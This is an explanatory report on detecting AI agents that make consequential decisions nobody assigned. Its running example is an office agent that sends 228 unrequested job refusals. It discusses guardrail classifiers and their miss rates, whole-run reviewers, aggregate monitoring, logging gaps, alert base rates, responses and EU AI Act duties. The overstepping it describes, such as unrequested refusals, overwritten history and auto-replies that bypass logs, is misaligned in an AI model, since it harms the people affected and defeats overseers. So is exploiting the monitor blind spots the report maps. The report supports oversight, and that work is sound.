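*AgentTrust* (2026) notes that most guardrails in production check one tool call at a time. Anthropic has published error rates for the one in its coding agent. A fast filter that leans towards blocking first decides whether to allow each risky action. If it would block the action, the model reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the oversteps. With the second review, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%.

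In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. "Clear the jobs inbox" is the same kind of instruction, so the classifier could miss the refusals for the same reason.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might bias the classifier, and the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. In the jobs case, such a classifier would receive the outgoing refusals but not the applications or the calendar, so it couldn't tell whether the agent had picked the names or found them on a recruiter's list. Anthropic also lets the agent edit files inside the user's project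 without this check, since programmers can review and undo those edits. If a mail agent had a similar exemption for moving messages between folders, the check would miss everything that goes wrong at the clinic.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account of an outside stress test, reports much worse figures. The classifier missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. The testers deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary coding. But an office agent that is allowed to invite people but not to choose whom to invite is in much the same position, because its permitted and forbidden actions are also close together.

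### A second model that reads the whole run

A reviewing model that reads the whole run can connect the 240 opened files with the 228 refusals. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) prompts its reviewer to consider separately whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope and whether its conduct was unsafe even if the user asked for it. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it re-examined coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. The two scores would help separate drift from deliberate repurposing in the jobs inbox, because a manager who typed "turn the rest down" would have requested the refusals.

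Published accuracy is moderate. *StepGuard* (2026) reports a small specialised model that judges whole runs correctly 83.0% of the time and single steps 84.8% of the time. Another specialised guard was better than its base model at judging whole runs but worse at judging single steps. *DriftNet* (2026) cites a benchmark on which even frontier models reached only 76.7% when judging whether a run was safe, measured by F1, which combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of real cases found. Those frontier models are older than the strongest models of late 2026. All these scores measure how well models detect unsafe conduct in general, and detecting a choice between applicants could be easier or harder.

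A typical session with Anthropic's coding agent exceeds 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read, so rereading all of it at every step is slow and expensive. To save time and money, the reviewer in *AgentTrust* reads only what has changed. An employer could instead wait until the run ends, but by then the refusals have gone out. Kaptein and colleagues note that checking afterwards may be the only option for a firm that uses another company's agent service and receives its logs but can't intercept its actions.

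### Patterns across many users

Developers can also look for patterns across many customers without staff reading the conversations. Anthropic's Clio uses a model to summarise each conversation while leaving out private details, groups similar summaries, and has a model describe each group. It discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes descriptions that still contain private information. On 19,476 synthetic chats, Clio identified the correct categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

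Clio can find harm that no single conversation reveals. It once found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke a rule, but Anthropic saw that the accounts were working together, which did. A developer could perhaps use a similar tool to discover that its office agent often ends up writing refusals when customers ask for scheduling.

However, Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for detecting rare behaviour, even when the consequences are serious, and can't prove that something isn't happening. For safety investigations, Anthropic keeps the small groups and can trace results to individual accounts. But it excludes some customers from these investigations, including trusted organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data. Hospitals and large employers seem likely to want such contracts.

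A low average risk score can hide serious cases. In its study of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, Anthropic had a model score groups of similar actions for risk from 1 to 10. Agents that monitored email and alerted staff to urgent business messages averaged 1.7. The clinic's agent does nearly the same work, and most of the time misjudging urgency does no harm. The study also found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

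Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe a companion method in which a model summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens, then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from the same user. Clicking a button on a website once might be software testing, but thousands of clicks may be advertising fraud. Human raters judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Accuracy is harder to measure for the combined reports, so reviewers check the interactions each report cites and a random sample of others. This method suits the retailer because its agent closes a few accounts every night, each for a reason that might look sensible on its own.

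*CLIOPATRA* (2026) shows that an attacker can still extract private information from Clio-style summaries. *Urania* (2025) offers a version with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that including or excluding any one person's data hardly changes the results. This guarantee also makes the version poorly suited to finding a single employer whose agent refused 228 people, since one employer's data should barely affect the results.

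### Deployer logs and complaints

The employer doesn't need such indirect methods because it has the mailbox, but what it can learn depends on what it records. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for employers and providers, including whether the logs are detailed enough to determine if a given decision was within the system's intended use. For an office agent, the logs would need to include the instruction, the people the agent considered, any criteria it wrote, and what happened to each person, not just a list of sent emails.

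A test misses decisions that its log leaves out, so Qu and colleagues counted a run only if their test recorded every channel the agent could use. Suppose the office agent set up an automatic reply in the mail system that rejected all further applicants. The mail system would send those refusals, so a log of the agent's own messages would miss them.

To protect the CVs in a complete log, Kaptein and colleagues suggest making the record of the agent's steps widely available for audits, but opening the contents only for investigations. They also warn that checks on single steps can miss gradual change if each step looks acceptable. An employer could catch such change by comparing this month's runs with earlier ones, but only if it has a baseline from before the change began.

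People the log may have missed can still complain to the employer. Complaints are most useful to the retailer, because customers notice when their accounts close. A refused applicant has little reason to complain about an ordinary refusal. If 1 in 200 did, the 228 refusals would produce about one complaint. If that applicant replied to the refusal email, her complaint would go to the jobs inbox, where the office agent might answer and file it. Complaints need an address that the agent doesn't handle, and each message the agent sends should state that software sent it.

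### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose a provider's customers make 1,000,000 runs, of which 2,000 contain a consequential decision (all figures here are hypothetical). The detector finds 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A second check examines the flagged runs, keeping 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms.

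| | Runs with a decision | Runs without one | Alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 2,000 | 998,000 | | |
| Flagged by the detector | 1,900 | 9,980 | 11,880 | 16% |
| Still flagged after the second check | 1,710 | 499 | 2,209 | 77% |

The detector's 1% error rate applies to 998,000 runs, so it produces 9,980 false alerts. Reviewing all 11,880 alerts at five minutes each would take 990 hours. Reviewing only the 2,209 that remain after the second check would take 184 hours, but the provider would find 85.5% of the cases instead of 95%. It would miss 290 runs, and if each of them refused as many people as the office agent did, they would affect about 66,000 people.

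Real results would probably be worse. The calculation assumes that the second check is as accurate on the runs the detector flags as on any others, but if one model wrongly flags a harmless run, another may well do the same. Checking single actions also gives each run many chances to set off an alarm. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured, a harmless run with 50 checked actions would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent.

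Searching where these decisions are more likely helps more than using a slightly better model. Suppose the provider ran the same detector only on 10,000 runs of agents connected to jobs mailboxes, and one in ten contained a decision. It would raise 1,040 alerts, of which 950 (91%) would be right. The employer can narrow the search more easily than the provider can, because it knows which mailboxes are for jobs.

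### What to do with an alert

The responses run from cheap to expensive, and a firm should generally try them in this order.

1. Pause the agent before its next step that affects anyone. A false alarm costs a delay, which is trivial for interview bookings but not at the clinic, unless patients' messages stay where staff will see them.
2. Ask the agent's owner a specific question, such as who should choose 12 people from 240. Needless questions use up the owner's attention.
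3. Switch the agent to draft-only mode. If the alarm was false, somebody has to send the messages by hand.
4. Tell the deployer, if the provider raised the alert. The message should go to someone who can change the agent's permissions, since the manager who typed the instruction may not be able to.
5. Reverse the effects by reopening applications, restoring accounts or moving messages back to the main inbox.
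6. Notify the people affected, say that software made the choice, and offer a fresh decision.

Pausing can be automatic even when only 16% of alerts are right, because a mistaken pause does little harm. But a person should confirm the case before anyone reverses a decision or announces anything, because a false alarm could lead the employer to tell 228 people that software had rejected them when a recruiter had read every application. Anthropic likewise doesn't take automatic enforcement action based solely on Clio's groups.

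When Anthropic's coding agent is blocked, it receives the reason and looks for a safer approach, so most false alarms lead to just one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops and a person takes over. If nobody is available, the run ends. Continuing after a block could work badly in an office, because an agent that can't send refusals might archive the applications and treat the inbox as clear. Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can push agents onto paths nobody anticipated. An alert about choosing between people should therefore block every route to the outcome or stop the run.

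Detectors also break down. *AgentTrust* marks an action for review whenever its reviewing model is unreachable, so a failure doesn't let actions through unchecked. A firm can first run a new rule in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, as Kaptein and colleagues advise.

### Duties to monitor and report

Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, deployers must monitor how a high-risk system operates and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform after sale. *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, within two to fifteen days depending on severity, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). The European Commission's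 *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the purpose of this reporting as giving authorities early warning of harmful patterns.

These duties cover only systems already classed as high-risk, so they are weakest where drift is most likely to go unnoticed. Monitoring would show that an office agent had started selecting people, but the Act requires it only for agents whose providers or deployers have already given them such a use. According to a sample answer in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a set of test questions about the Act, the six-month rule for logs doesn't apply to a system outside the high-risk category. So the employer could delete the only evidence of the refusals on Monday without breaching that rule, though data-protection law may require it to account for them.

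Nannini and colleagues' reading would narrow this gap, because they hold that an agent that screens CVs or ranks candidates falls within Annex III however its provider describes it. But Gardhouse and colleagues consider it unsettled whether authorities may classify an agent by its actual use rather than its stated purpose. Even if they may, the employer would first have to notice that the agent was screening candidates. None of the high-risk duties applies to hiring systems before December 2027.

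One reporting duty applies regardless of how anyone uses the agent. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act treats as posing systemic risk, to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office. This duty could cover an office agent built on such a model, but one employer's refusals might not count as a serious incident, and the model's provider would have to hear of them first.

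### Whether it is safer not to know

A developer that monitors its agents may increase its own liability. Once it has a report showing that its office agent rejects applicants without being asked to, it can hardly argue in court that nobody could have foreseen this. Similarly, an employer that discovers its agent is selecting applicants and lets it continue probably becomes a provider under the AI Act, and Colorado's sixty-day period for correcting violations does not cover those committed knowingly. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise both developers and employers not to check for such decisions.

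The advice is poor because negligence law also considers what a careful firm should have known. As developers publish more about detecting unwanted behaviour, claimants can more easily show that another developer could have done the same. A first check costs $49 per 100,000 conversations, so a developer would struggle to argue that it was too expensive, though following up the alerts costs far more. Avoiding a check despite suspecting a problem may itself be careless. The developer also loses the chance to fix the agent before more people are harmed, and much of the added liability comes from knowing about a problem and doing nothing.

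This reply has limits. A developer that has promised a hospital not to retain its data isn't careless for failing to read that data, though it could offer the hospital a detector to run on its own systems. It is also unclear how much a developer knows when a detector that is right 16% of the time flags a run. A developer is probably in the worst position if it has 11,880 alerts on file that nobody has opened, since a claimant could show that it had the warning. Before switching the detector on, a developer should decide who will read the alerts.

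Lawmakers can reduce the legal risk developers face when they look for decisions nobody assigned. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, notes that the Commission doesn't treat an incident report on a systemic-risk model as an admission of wrongdoing. That should reassure developers who deal with the AI Office, but it may not stop an injured patient from using the facts in the report.

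The employer has the weakest case for not looking, because it could open its agent's sent folder once a week without special access or an advanced model. There it would find 228 refusals that nobody had asked for.
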